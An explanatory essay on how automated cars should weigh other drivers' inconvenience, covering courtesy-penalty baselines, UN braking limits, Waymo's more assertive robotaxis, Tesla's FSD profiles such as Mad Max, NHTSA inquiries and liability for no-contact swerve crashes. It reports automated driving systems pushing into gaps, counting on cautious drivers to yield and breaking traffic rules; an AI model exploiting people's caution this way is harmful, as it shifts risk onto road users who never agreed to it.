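courtesy penalty = max(0, the driver's cost − her cost under the baseline)

The baseline is one of the three described earlier: the car absent, fully helpful or continuing as before. The choice of baseline matters in their right-turn simulation but not in their simulated lane changes and left turns, because in those the human driver would have kept her speed under all three.

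Suppose she loses 3 units of utility by waiting for the car and none by turning immediately. The car loses 2 units by braking to let her out, and the planner weights the courtesy penalty at 1.

| Baseline | Her cost under it | Car's total if it goes first | Car's total if it brakes | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 | 3 | 2 | The driver |
| Car fully helpful | 0 | 3 | 2 | The driver |
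| Car continues as before | 3 | 0 | 2 | The car |

The car's preferences and hers are identical in all three rows. Only the standard for what counts as an inconvenience has changed.

The two generous baselines can give different results in heavier traffic. If ten other cars are following the automated one, she would have to wait even if it were absent, so the first baseline assigns no penalty for her wait. A fully helpful car would stop and hold the others back, so the helpful baseline penalises the automated car for every second that it doesn't. Yet few people would call a driver exploitative for failing to stop the traffic behind him.

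Taking the present course as the baseline has a worse fault, because it accepts whatever the car has already done. Philosophers raise a similar objection to measuring fairness by what bargainers would rationally agree to. A tourist who sells her phone cheaply after a burglary may be bargaining rationally, but the burglary has lowered the price she will accept. Similarly, once a car has begun to edge across a lane line, its present course leads into the lane. Taken literally, Sun and colleagues' formula updates the baseline ten times a second, so the baseline would soon include the intrusion. Their lane-change simulations avoid this problem by keeping the baseline fixed.

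For most traffic, a better baseline is what the driver could have done if everyone had followed the priority rules. If she is pulling out of a side road onto the car's road, she would have had to wait, so her baseline cost is 3 and the car goes. If the car faces a stop sign instead, her baseline cost is 0 and the car waits. With the baseline of carrying on as before, the car goes first in both situations, which is wrong when it faces the stop sign. When two lanes become one and cars are taking turns, the priority baseline includes a place for the merging car, so the car incurs no penalty for using it.

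Choosing a baseline doesn't settle how heavily to penalize the car for falling short of it. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the penalty for going first is only 1.5, and the car goes first under every baseline in the table. Sun and colleagues admit that this weight is hard to set. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when no passengers are on board. That seems right, since an empty robotaxi gains too little by going first to justify making someone brake.

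### Limits that time savings can't override

If a planner weighs the human driver's inconvenience against the time it saves, a large enough saving can always outweigh the inconvenience. A designer could instead set limits that the planner may never cross, however much time it would save. At least five such limits are plausible, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

One possible limit is that the car never makes anyone give up their right of way. This forbids the slip-road merge, where the hatchback driver has right of way, and lets a car on the main road keep going past a side road. The limit works badly when a learner stalls halfway out of that side road. He didn't have right of way, so the car is allowed to keep bearing down on him to hurry him up, although the decent thing is to slow down and give him time.

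One possible limit is that the car makes only those moves that would be safe if nobody else reacted. This rules out the selfish left turn in Sun and colleagues' simulations, where the oncoming driver has to brake to avoid a crash, and so protects her even if she is looking at her phone. But it may allow the slip-road merge. Both cars are doing 100 km/h, so if the woman in the hatchback never reacts, she follows 20 metres behind. A bold driver might stay there, but a careful one will drop back, so the burden of the merge still falls on careful drivers under this limit. Designers could also require the merge to be safe even if the car then had to brake hard, but in dense traffic such a car might never merge.

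**A cap on braking.** The car may make someone slow down, but only gently. Regulators have used this idea in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car in its lane, and in some cases change lanes, at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The car must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down, especially when the lane change isn't urgent. If the traffic makes it necessary and no traffic rule is more specific, these numbers apply:

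| | Ordinary lane change | Minimum-risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking the car may demand | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| Delay before the approaching driver brakes | 0.4 or 1.4 s | 0, 0.4 or 1.4 s |
| Smallest gap as she slows | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
| Smallest starting gap if she is no faster than the car | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |

A minimum-risk manoeuvre is what the car does when the person in the driver's seat fails to take over or something serious breaks. The shorter delays apply only if the car has given enough warning by drifting towards the line with the approaching vehicle in view. From these numbers, the gap that the car needs behind it is

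speed difference × delay + (speed difference)² / (2 × braking) + car's speed × smallest gap in seconds

If the car is doing 100 km/h and a driver is approaching from behind at 130, an ordinary lane change needs a gap of 43 metres with the short delay or 51 with the long one. She then has to brake firmly for about 2.8 seconds, but this is well short of an emergency. The regulation uses the term "imminent collision risk" only for situations that need braking of at least 5 m/s². When the sensors detect nobody, the car must still assume that someone is approaching just out of range at 30 km/h over the limit, capped at 160 km/h.

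The regulation requires more of the automated car than the car may require of other drivers. If a vehicle going 30 km/h slower cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as it has slightly more than a second before impact, or about nine metres, and the other vehicle was visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. This requirement assumes that the automated car can brake at 6 m/s², twice the deceleration it may require of a driver behind it in an ordinary lane change. The difference is sensible because the driver behind may not be watching the road, whereas the automated car monitors it constantly.

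These limits would stop the slip-road merge. At 100 km/h a one-second gap is 28 metres, and the car had only 20. A minimum-risk manoeuvre would need just over 19, so the same merge would be legal as part of one. But a cap on braking is a poor guide when the danger comes from other traffic. A driver with a van close behind her may be able to slow at 2 m/s² easily, but the van could still hit her. The cap also doesn't protect the resident of a narrow street who always waves others through at walking pace, since he hardly brakes at all.

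**A car should not treat drivers worse for being cautious.** Engineers can check this by rerunning a manoeuvre in which the car went ahead of a cautious driver, keeping the gap and speeds the same but changing the planner's estimate of the driver from cautious to bold. If the car now waits, it treated the cautious driver worse because of her caution. This test catches the car that merged ahead of every cautious driver and waited for every bold one, even though its merges almost always succeeded. If the gap weren't held fixed, the limit would forbid a car from choosing a four-second gap over a one-second gap, simply because careful drivers tend to leave longer gaps.

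The limit fails badly with a car that cuts in front of everybody, because such a car meets it by treating cautious drivers no worse than anyone else. People may also game the limit if designers go further and make cars gentler towards anyone who seems timid. A driver could learn to wobble, for example, so that robotaxis keep out of his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a moral hazard, in which a duty not to take advantage of vulnerable people can let them take advantage in turn.

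One possible limit is that a car should do only what would still work if every car did it. Suppose a car always merges into the two-second gaps that careful drivers leave. One such car delays a driver by about a second. If every car did it, careful drivers could never keep a gap for long and would give up trying, and the gaps that the cars relied on would disappear. The limit rightly rules out this habit, which depends on most people not having it. However, it also rules out taking the quieter of two toll booths, which wrongs nobody even though the booth would stop being quieter if everyone chose it. The limit works only for conduct that uses up other people's restraint, so a designer has to identify that conduct before applying it.

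Exploitation in the ordinary, accusing sense seems to need two of these limits at once. The priority rules usually show whether the car took something it had no right to, which makes the gain unfair. The rerun shows whether it did so because the driver was cautious. If the slip-road car would have waited for a bold driver in the same hatchback, it exploited the woman who was there. If it would have pushed in ahead of anyone, it was pushy, and perhaps dangerous, but it didn't exploit her caution. On the narrow street, a car that slows down and accepts the resident's wave has done nothing wrong, but one that stops slowing down because it expects the wave is forcing him to give way when he used to do it as a favour.

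### The rules in late 2026

Along with the cap on braking, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to give priority to others under the traffic rules and to change lanes in a way that is predictable and manageable for other road users. The numbers above are from the version in force since January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can judge and cope with the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

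The broader UN regulation on automated driving, which the forum approved that month, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) has circulated the draft as Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless countries block it within six months of the notice. Its general standard is that automated driving must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and would not presume any one method better than the others.

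The regulation also has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain's proposal to let cars use on-ramps normally is fair enough for a car taking its turn, but the word "unreasonable" leaves open what a baseline has to settle. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

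Britain is writing its own principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to authorise. The government published a draft in June in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed in September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The draft requires cars to behave predictably, to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and to be considerate around people at greater risk, including cyclists, older adults and disabled people. It sets no limit on how hard a car may make others brake.

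This is closer than the UN's numbers to a rule against disadvantaging people for being cautious. But it doesn't list cautious drivers, and its wording concerns risk, so a car could still go when it was their turn as long as it did so safely. It does list older drivers, and a regulator who wanted to protect people with slow reactions could start there.

Another of the draft's principles is that data from human drivers should represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to the traffic rules. Those are the right people to compare a self-driving car with, but training a response model only on them could cause trouble, because the model would predict that nearly everyone notices a merging car and makes room for it.

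## Assertiveness in robotaxis and driver-assistance systems

Current rules leave companies much freedom over how assertively their cars drive, and two American companies have used it differently. Waymo sets the driving style of its robotaxis itself and changes it through software updates. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. In many Teslas, the driver picks the system's driving style from a menu.

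### Waymo's cars stop giving up their turn

Waymo's cars used to be so polite that other drivers dreaded getting stuck behind one. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that this had changed (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

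Bindley's examples mix assertive driving with plain traffic violations. The table separates them, and adds one from a radio interview with Bindley, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*

| What people reported | Did it break a traffic rule? | Did anyone have to give way? |
|---|---|---|
| Going first at a four-way stop after arriving first | No | Yes, but it was the Waymo's turn |
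| Setting off from a four-way stop alongside the next car, out of turn | Yes | Possibly |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed the front of the car | Unclear | No, but it startled him |
| Two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel | Unclear | Nobody reported braking |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Usually | Nobody reported braking |
| Making a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign | Yes | Nobody reported braking |
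| Rolling through a stop sign | Yes, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully | Nobody reported braking |

The way the cars treat other people has changed most clearly at four-way stops. When a Waymo and another car arrived together, the Waymo used to let the other car go every time. Now, if the Waymo arrives first, it is more likely to go first. The experiments on bullying support this kind of assertiveness, in which a car takes its own turn. Going out of turn is different because it takes another driver's turn.

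Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. This was a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the software predicted that children would wait for the cars, because drivers have to stop for these buses whether or not a child is in the road.

A car can also break a rule without pressuring other drivers. Ludwick gives the example of a delivery lorry blocking the lane on a street with a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round it, as a human driver would. Crossing is pushy only if it makes an oncoming driver brake, as the selfish car did in Sun and colleagues' simulations.

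Ludwick's reason for the change is a good one. One regular passenger told Bindley about sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Anyone queuing behind that Waymo would have been stuck too. Avoiding such delays justifies going round obstacles and taking turns promptly, but not jumping the queue at a junction.

The change itself creates a risk because people had got used to the old behaviour. A San Francisco driver who has learned that Waymos always wait may set off at a four-way stop just as the Waymo does. The pedestrian in the table said the car's acceleration caught him off guard, and he concluded that Waymo had made its software more aggressive. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so an update to its driving style could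 surprise people in many places at once.

### From Assertive to Mad Max

Tesla has experimented with named driving styles since at least 2018. That year it offered a mode called Mad Max, after the films about violent car chases, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that the mode was in beta testing and that Tesla removed it after a public outcry.

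FSD got its own profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, in October 2021 with version 10.3 of the test software. InsideEVs reported that they affected how closely the car followed others, how often it changed lanes to go faster, how it handled yellow lights and whether it could roll through stop signs. Average and Assertive both allowed rolling stops. In normal driving, though, the profiles were hard to tell apart.

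In February 2022, Tesla agreed to a recall that disabled the rolling stops in nearly 54,000 cars. The cars could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The feature broke the law, but Tesla hadn't designed it to make anyone yield. It was dangerous mainly because the car might fail to detect someone.

In October 2024, Tesla renamed the profiles to Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. A year later it added a slower profile called Sloth, and it brought back Mad Max a week after that, according to Electrek. The Puerto Rican edition of Tesla's Model Y manual defines all five profiles in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

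| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | At or below the limit | Not described |
| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, very few lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

The car bases its speed on the profile as well as speed limits, the speed of nearby vehicles, navigation data and records from other Teslas.

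Tesla has presented Mad Max both as a polite way to hurry and as a wilder way to drive. Its AI chief recommended the mode for people who are late for a flight or a school pickup. Tesla also reposted a description of the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace", according to *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025). Notebookcheck, which carried the AI chief's advice, wrote that the mode moves into the fastest traffic without cutting anyone off and stops fully at every stop sign. But Engadget reported that cars using Mad Max were soon rolling through stop signs and speeding.

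By 2026 Tesla was using "assertive" mainly to describe speed. In its August release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), the company explains that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. A car's maximum speed doesn't determine whether it takes other drivers' turns or pushes in front of them, so those drivers can infer little from the label about what to expect.

### What the American regulator is asking

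The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was in contact with Tesla about Mad Max within days of its release. Shepardson reported on 24 October 2025 that the agency wanted more information after social media posts about cars exceeding speed limits. NHTSA also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

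Some coverage confused this inquiry with a broader investigation that NHTSA had opened on 7 October, before Mad Max came out. That investigation, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

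In December, NHTSA sent Tesla formal questions about red lights, wrong-way driving, improper use of lanes and railway crossings in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then, the agency had 62 complaints from the public, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. For each incident, NHTSA asks for 33 details, including the software version and whether the car alerted the driver, but not which speed profile the driver had chosen. The request doesn't mention Mad Max. Even if Tesla answers in full, NHTSA may not be able to tell whether the bolder profiles cause more violations.

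NHTSA asks for a timeline of each crash, including what the car planned to do. This could show whether a car planned to run a red light or failed to detect it. But the questions are about signals, signs and road markings. A Tesla that obeyed all of these but repeatedly made other drivers brake would not meet the definition of the suspected defect.

Tesla asked for more time in January 2026, when it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). In March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave it a further extension, until 17 April, to provide the last details about individual crashes. By November 2026 there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the investigation, moved it to the next stage or obtained a recall. Electrek reported in March that NHTSA had upgraded a separate FSD investigation, into how the system copes with poor visibility.

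### What a driving style changes

A driving style can change how fast a car goes, how closely it follows others, how often it changes lanes and how small a gap it will move into. Of these, the gap matters most to the driver behind. Tesla's manual and release notes don't give a minimum gap for any profile, so it's unclear whether the Mad Max profile cuts in more closely than the Chill profile or only changes lanes more often.

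A car that changes lanes more often can make more drivers brake, even if the gaps stay the same. If one lane change in five makes another driver brake, a car that changes lanes 10 times on a journey makes two drivers brake, and one that changes lanes 20 times makes four brake.

Extra speed can help or harm other drivers. If a car pulls out at 100 km/h in front of a driver doing 130, that driver has to slow by 30 km/h, but only by 10 if the car is doing 120. But the faster car catches up with more vehicles, so it has to pull out more often, and any crash is likely to be worse.

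Following distance mostly affects the driver in front. Other carmakers' customers know this setting best, because adaptive cruise control usually lets drivers choose how much room to leave. At 100 km/h, switching from a two-second gap to a one-second gap cuts the distance to the next car from 56 metres to 28. The shorter gap puts pressure on the driver ahead and removes a space that a merging driver might have used.

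The Israeli company Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers including Volkswagen and the Chinese brand Zeekr, has published a way to calculate a safe gap. It is part of a set of rules from 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The idea is that if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the driver behind should still be able to stop in time. If both are travelling at speed v, and she doesn't speed up before she reacts, the gap has to be at least

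v × her reaction time + v² / (2 × her braking) − v² / (2 × the front car's hardest braking)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the driver behind takes a second to react, and the self-driving car in front can brake at 8 m/s². That car has to leave 44 metres in front of her if its designers assume she will brake at 6 m/s², but only 35 metres if they assume 7 m/s². Designers can make the car more assertive by assuming that drivers brake harder. This could endanger an older driver who reacts slowly, because she needs more room than the formula allows.

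Driving styles would be easier to compare if companies published how often each one makes other people brake. Tesla's manual and release notes don't give this figure for any profile, and Waymo gave Bindley crash statistics, which don't measure this.

### Whether these cars count on yielding

Mobileye's formula assumes that the driver behind can brake, but it doesn't require the car to predict whether she will. Assertive driving therefore doesn't prove that a car uses influence-aware planning, and a driver in the next lane can't tell whether the car that just pulled in front of her has an influence-aware planner or a reactive one. Engineers can make a reactive planner more assertive by reducing the distance it keeps from other vehicles, and an influence-aware planner more assertive by raising the value of time. In the merge example, raising the value of going first from 4 to 6 lowers the required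 probability of yielding from 0.92 to 0.88.

Waymo and Tesla have both at least worked on predicting how people respond. Tolstaya and colleagues at Waymo published a conditional behaviour prediction model in 2021. At a Tesla event in 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, now the company's head of AI, presented a planner that jointly worked out paths for the car and the people around it. For each person, it compared going first with giving way. This is close to how the research planners work, though Tesla's cars may make decisions differently now.

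Since then, Tesla has replaced much of its hand-written code with a neural network that learns to drive from video of human drivers. Such a network can learn to rely on other drivers' reactions without having a separate, recognisable response model. Tesla could check for this by replaying merges with a driver who never reacts, the same test that can reveal a planner's intent.

Outsiders can't run that test, and crash reports don't always help. On 25 March 2026, a Tesla Model Y in Batavia, Illinois, turned left and collided with an oncoming pickup that had the right of way. The crash killed a passenger in the Tesla and injured its driver and two other people. Tesla told NHTSA that its driver-assistance system was engaged and that the car was turning at 24 mph (39 km/h), according to *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026).

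The car may have failed to detect the pickup, misjudged its speed or predicted that it would slow down. The car would have been relying on the pickup to yield only in the last case. Tesla has video and other data from the crash that might show which of these happened, but it withheld the software version and its account of the crash as confidential business information.

### Who chooses and who brakes

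A Tesla driver who chooses Mad Max saves time by delaying other drivers, but saves far more than they lose. Suppose the car covers 30 km of motorway at 120 km/h instead of 105, which saves about two minutes. It makes ten other drivers slow down, and each loses 1.3 seconds, as the hatchback driver did in the slip-road merge. Together they lose 13 seconds, so Mad Max would be the right choice if time were all that mattered.

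But each of those ten drivers also runs a small risk of being hit from behind, and nobody asked them whether they accept it. They can't see which profile the Tesla is using, so they can't give a Mad Max car extra room. The people inside the Tesla share some of the risk, as the death in Batavia shows, but they also gain the two minutes, and one of them chose the profile.

Even the driver who chooses the profile has limited control. According to Tesla's manual, drivers are driving the car at all times and can override FSD whenever they are uncomfortable. But they can no longer set an exact maximum speed in the versions with five profiles, and Elluswamy confirmed in August that this option won't return, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Confirms It Won't Restore FSD's Custom Max Speed Feature* (2026). One owner had complained to NHTSA about its removal the previous October, writing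 that even the Standard profile often sped on highways and made "aggressive lane changes" to pass slower vehicles, according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025).

Driving profiles that combine speed with lane-changing can push drivers towards a bolder style than they want. A tester for Teslarati found that Tesla's Hurry profile wouldn't go more than 10 mph (16 km/h) over the limit, while Mad Max would keep up with surrounding traffic. Someone who only wants to match fast traffic may have to accept more frequent lane changes too. Tesla doesn't have to combine the two, since the New Zealand edition of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has no profiles and lets drivers choose how far above the speed limit the car may go.

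A driver in a hurry will probably never meet those ten people again, but Waymo's robotaxis drive among the same residents every day. The company depends on cities tolerating its cars, so it has a reason to care about people outside them. It also has a reason to favour speed, since faster trips let each car carry more paying passengers.

Tesla may soon give its drivers' wishes even more weight. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in July that a future version of FSD would remember when drivers intervene and adapt to their preferences, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. If a driver presses the accelerator every time the car waits for a bigger gap, software that learns from this could start to take smaller gaps, and a driver who has to brake behind the car would have no way to correct it.

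Tesla could let people personalise their speed within the limit, choice of lane and parking preferences, while keeping the smallest gap the car will accept the same for everyone. It could also treat hard braking by a driver behind as a correction, like an intervention from the driver inside. The cars already have rear cameras that could detect this braking.

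## Who pays when another driver swerves and nothing touches

Suppose the woman in the hatchback swerves instead of braking when the automated car moves in 20 metres ahead of her. She hits the crash barrier, breaks her wrist and wrecks her car, a loss of $100,000 in all. The automated car finishes its merge and drives on undamaged.

She could claim compensation in the United States, Germany, France or Britain, because none of their general liability rules requires contact. The four countries differ a good deal in what she has to prove. Her claim is also harder to prove without contact, because there is no dent or paint mark to show that the other car was there.

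### Negligence and defective design in the United States

American liability law varies by state, but a negligence claim has the same main parts everywhere. The driver who swerved has to show that the company operating the self-driving car owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss.

The duty is easy to establish, because road users owe one another reasonable care. To prove the breach, she could point to section 21658 of California's Vehicle Code, which forbids drivers to leave their lane until they can do so with reasonable safety. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, breaking such a law creates a presumption of negligence if it causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. The company would struggle to argue that the rule applies only to humans, because the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules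 for commercial self-driving services, makes it certify that its software is designed to obey the Vehicle Code, except where safety requires otherwise.

The company might then argue that her own swerve caused the crash, because a calm driver would have braked. The sudden emergency doctrine helps her answer this. In *Leo v. Dunham* (1953), the California Supreme Court explained that someone who faces sudden danger through no fault of her own need not show the judgement expected of her in calmer moments. She loses this protection if she helped to create the emergency, for instance by speeding. Colorado's Supreme Court abolished the separate jury instruction on sudden emergencies in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), partly because the ordinary standard of care already takes the circumstances into account. A driver there can still argue that she had no time to think, even without the instruction.

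If both sides were careless, most states divide the loss. California has done so since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). If a jury there puts 20% of the blame on a driver with $100,000 in losses, she recovers $80,000, and if it puts 60% on her, she recovers $40,000. In Texas she would also get $80,000 in the first case but nothing in the second, because section 33.001 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code bars recovery by anyone who is more than 50% responsible. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still generally refuse compensation to a person whose own negligence contributed at all.

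She could also claim that the car's design was defective. California has allowed bystanders to bring such claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so she need not have bought or ridden in the car. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The obvious alternative design is the same car with a larger minimum gap. The company would then have to justify the smaller gap by the time it saves, and the car's overall crash record would be only part of the evidence.

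### When nobody can identify the car

All this assumes the hatchback driver knows whose car cut in. Many American drivers have uninsured-motorist cover, which also pays for injuries caused by a driver who was never found. In California, section 11580.2 of the Insurance Code requires physical contact with the unknown car for that cover to apply. Texas has a similar condition in section 1952.104 of its Insurance Code. If she can't identify the car and it never touched hers, she gets nothing from this part of her policy in either state, even if she can describe the merge well.

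The condition is meant to stop drivers who fall asleep and hit a barrier from blaming a car that never existed, but it also excludes honest claims. Georgia law has a less drastic safeguard. It allows a no-contact claim if an eyewitness other than the claimant corroborates the description of what happened.

A robotaxi is easier to trace than most phantom cars because it has markings and the company knows where each of its cars was at any moment. A driver who remembers only a white car with sensors on its roof may have enough to start an enquiry. A privately owned car using driver assistance looks like any other, and a claim would normally be made first against the person behind its wheel, who is supposed to be supervising the system.

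### Liability without fault in Germany and France

In Germany, the driver who swerved does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), a vehicle's keeper is liable for injury or damage arising from its operation, unless force majeure caused it. For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the company that runs it.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied this to no-contact crashes in *Haftung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2016). According to the headnote, the vehicle's presence isn't enough. Its driving, or some other influence on traffic, must have contributed to the damage. The automated car meets this condition if she swerved because it moved in, but not if it stayed on the slip road and she swerved to avoid a fox.

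She doesn't have to show that swerving was the best response. The BGH has held, for example in a 2005 decision (VI ZR 168/04), that even an objectively unnecessary evasive movement can count against the vehicle that provoked it. *Verkehrsunfallhaftung* (2010) concerned a motorcyclist who had crashed while taking evasive action. The BGH set aside the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back for a new hearing.

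Claimants can still lose under a similar test. In *Betriebsgefahr und "berührungsloser" Unfall* (2023), the local court in Neu-Ulm, Bavaria, asked whether the other vehicle's driving had influenced the claimant's manoeuvre in any way, and dismissed the claim.

Her own car was also in operation, so German courts divide the loss between the two keepers by weighing how far each vehicle contributed, including any fault. A driver who runs into the car ahead on a motorway may be presumed to have been too close or inattentive. The BGH's *Haftungsverteilung bei Auffahrunfall auf der Autobahn* (2016) accepts that a lane change by the car ahead can undermine this presumption, but the driver behind has to prove the lane change. A December 2024 decision, published by Haufe, applies similar reasoning to a motorcyclist who fell while riding behind a car, without touching it. The appeal court had made the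 car's side pay 40% of the loss, but the BGH sent the case back because the rider might be presumed at fault. The hatchback driver's best protection is therefore a recording of the merge.

France sets an even lower bar. The 1985 Badinter law covers the victims of any traffic accident in which a motor vehicle is "involved", a term French courts read broadly. A vehicle that touches the victim's car counts almost automatically, while in a no-contact crash the victim has to show that the vehicle played some part. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held in 2012 that mere presence at the scene is not enough. In 2019 (case 18-14.948), however, it held that a tractor was involved when a driver lost control while moving back into lane after overtaking it, even though nothing suggested that the tractor's driver had done anything wrong.

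On that reading, a car that merges in front of someone who then swerves is plainly involved, even if it merged perfectly. But the law treats drivers less generously than pedestrians and cyclists. As a driver, the woman can lose some or all of her compensation if she was at fault. If she had been on a bicycle, she would have been compensated for her injuries except in rare cases, chiefly if her own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident.

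### Britain's insurer pays first

In Britain, section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to find a mistake in the software. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The section refers to an accident "caused by" the vehicle and does not mention contact. Under section 8, this includes an accident the vehicle only partly caused. A driver who swerved away from a merging car therefore has a good claim on the plain wording, although her own carelessness can reduce the amount she recovers.

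The Act doesn't define causation, which makes some edge cases difficult. Suppose the automated car merges in turn where a lane ends, with plenty of room, and a nervous driver swerves anyway. In a sense the car caused the accident, but a court may doubt that Parliament meant an insurer to pay for a faultless manoeuvre. French courts would probably have little difficulty treating the car as involved.

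The 2018 Act originally applied to vehicles on a government list. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with an authorisation system, which requires vehicles to be able to drive themselves safely and legally. The full system is due in 2027. A car outside these schemes falls under ordinary negligence law, which doesn't require contact either. The duty to stop after an accident, in section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, also doesn't require contact. It applies when an accident happens "owing to the presence of" a vehicle on a road.

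| | What she has to show about the other car | Does she have to prove fault? | Effect of her own fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Careless driving or a defective design caused her loss | Yes for negligence, no for a design defect | Reduces her compensation |
| Germany | Its driving contributed to the crash | No, though fault affects how the loss is divided | Reduces or removes her compensation |
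| France | It played some part in the crash | No | Reduces or removes her compensation |
| Britain, authorised vehicle | It at least partly caused the crash | No | Reduces her compensation |

### Which swerves a company has to report

A regulator may learn of the crash even if she never makes a claim. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A vehicle counts as involved if it contributes, or someone alleges that it contributed, to another vehicle's impact with a road user or property, for example by steering, braking or accelerating. The hatchback's impact with the barrier therefore qualifies, provided the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

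Whether the company has to file a report then depends on how badly the swerve ends.

| Result of the swerve | Robotaxi | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Her car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| An airbag inflates in her car | Within five days | Within five days |
| A truck tows her car away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
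| She drives away with more than $1,000 of damage | By the middle of the following month | No report |
| She drives away with $1,000 of damage or less | No report | No report |
| She misses the barrier | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company has notice of the crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA counts information in any form and from any source as notice, such as a news story, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a report from the company's own vehicles. In a no-contact crash, the automated car's rear sensors may well have recorded the hatchback hitting the barrier, but if nobody at the company has looked at the recording, it is unclear whether the company has "received" the information. A company that set its software to search for crashes behind its cars would find more of them and have to report more, so it could keep its published record cleaner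 by never searching.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, NHTSA considered comments on the order's definitions of a crash and of notice but kept both. It said it was planning a permanent rule to replace the order. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies. The agency will therefore not hear about drivers who swerve and recover, and may not hear about all those who swerve and hit something.

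California largely relies on the same reports. Its earlier rule for test vehicles, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, covered any collision "originating from the operation of the autonomous vehicle", and it was arguable whether that included a crash caused by another driver's swerve. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies running commercial services must now send the state the full federal report for each crash in California. If the federal government rescinds its reporting order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

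The California DMV rules also let the state investigate a merge that nobody had to report. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car make an unsafe lane change can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about an incident after a credible report from a member of the public.

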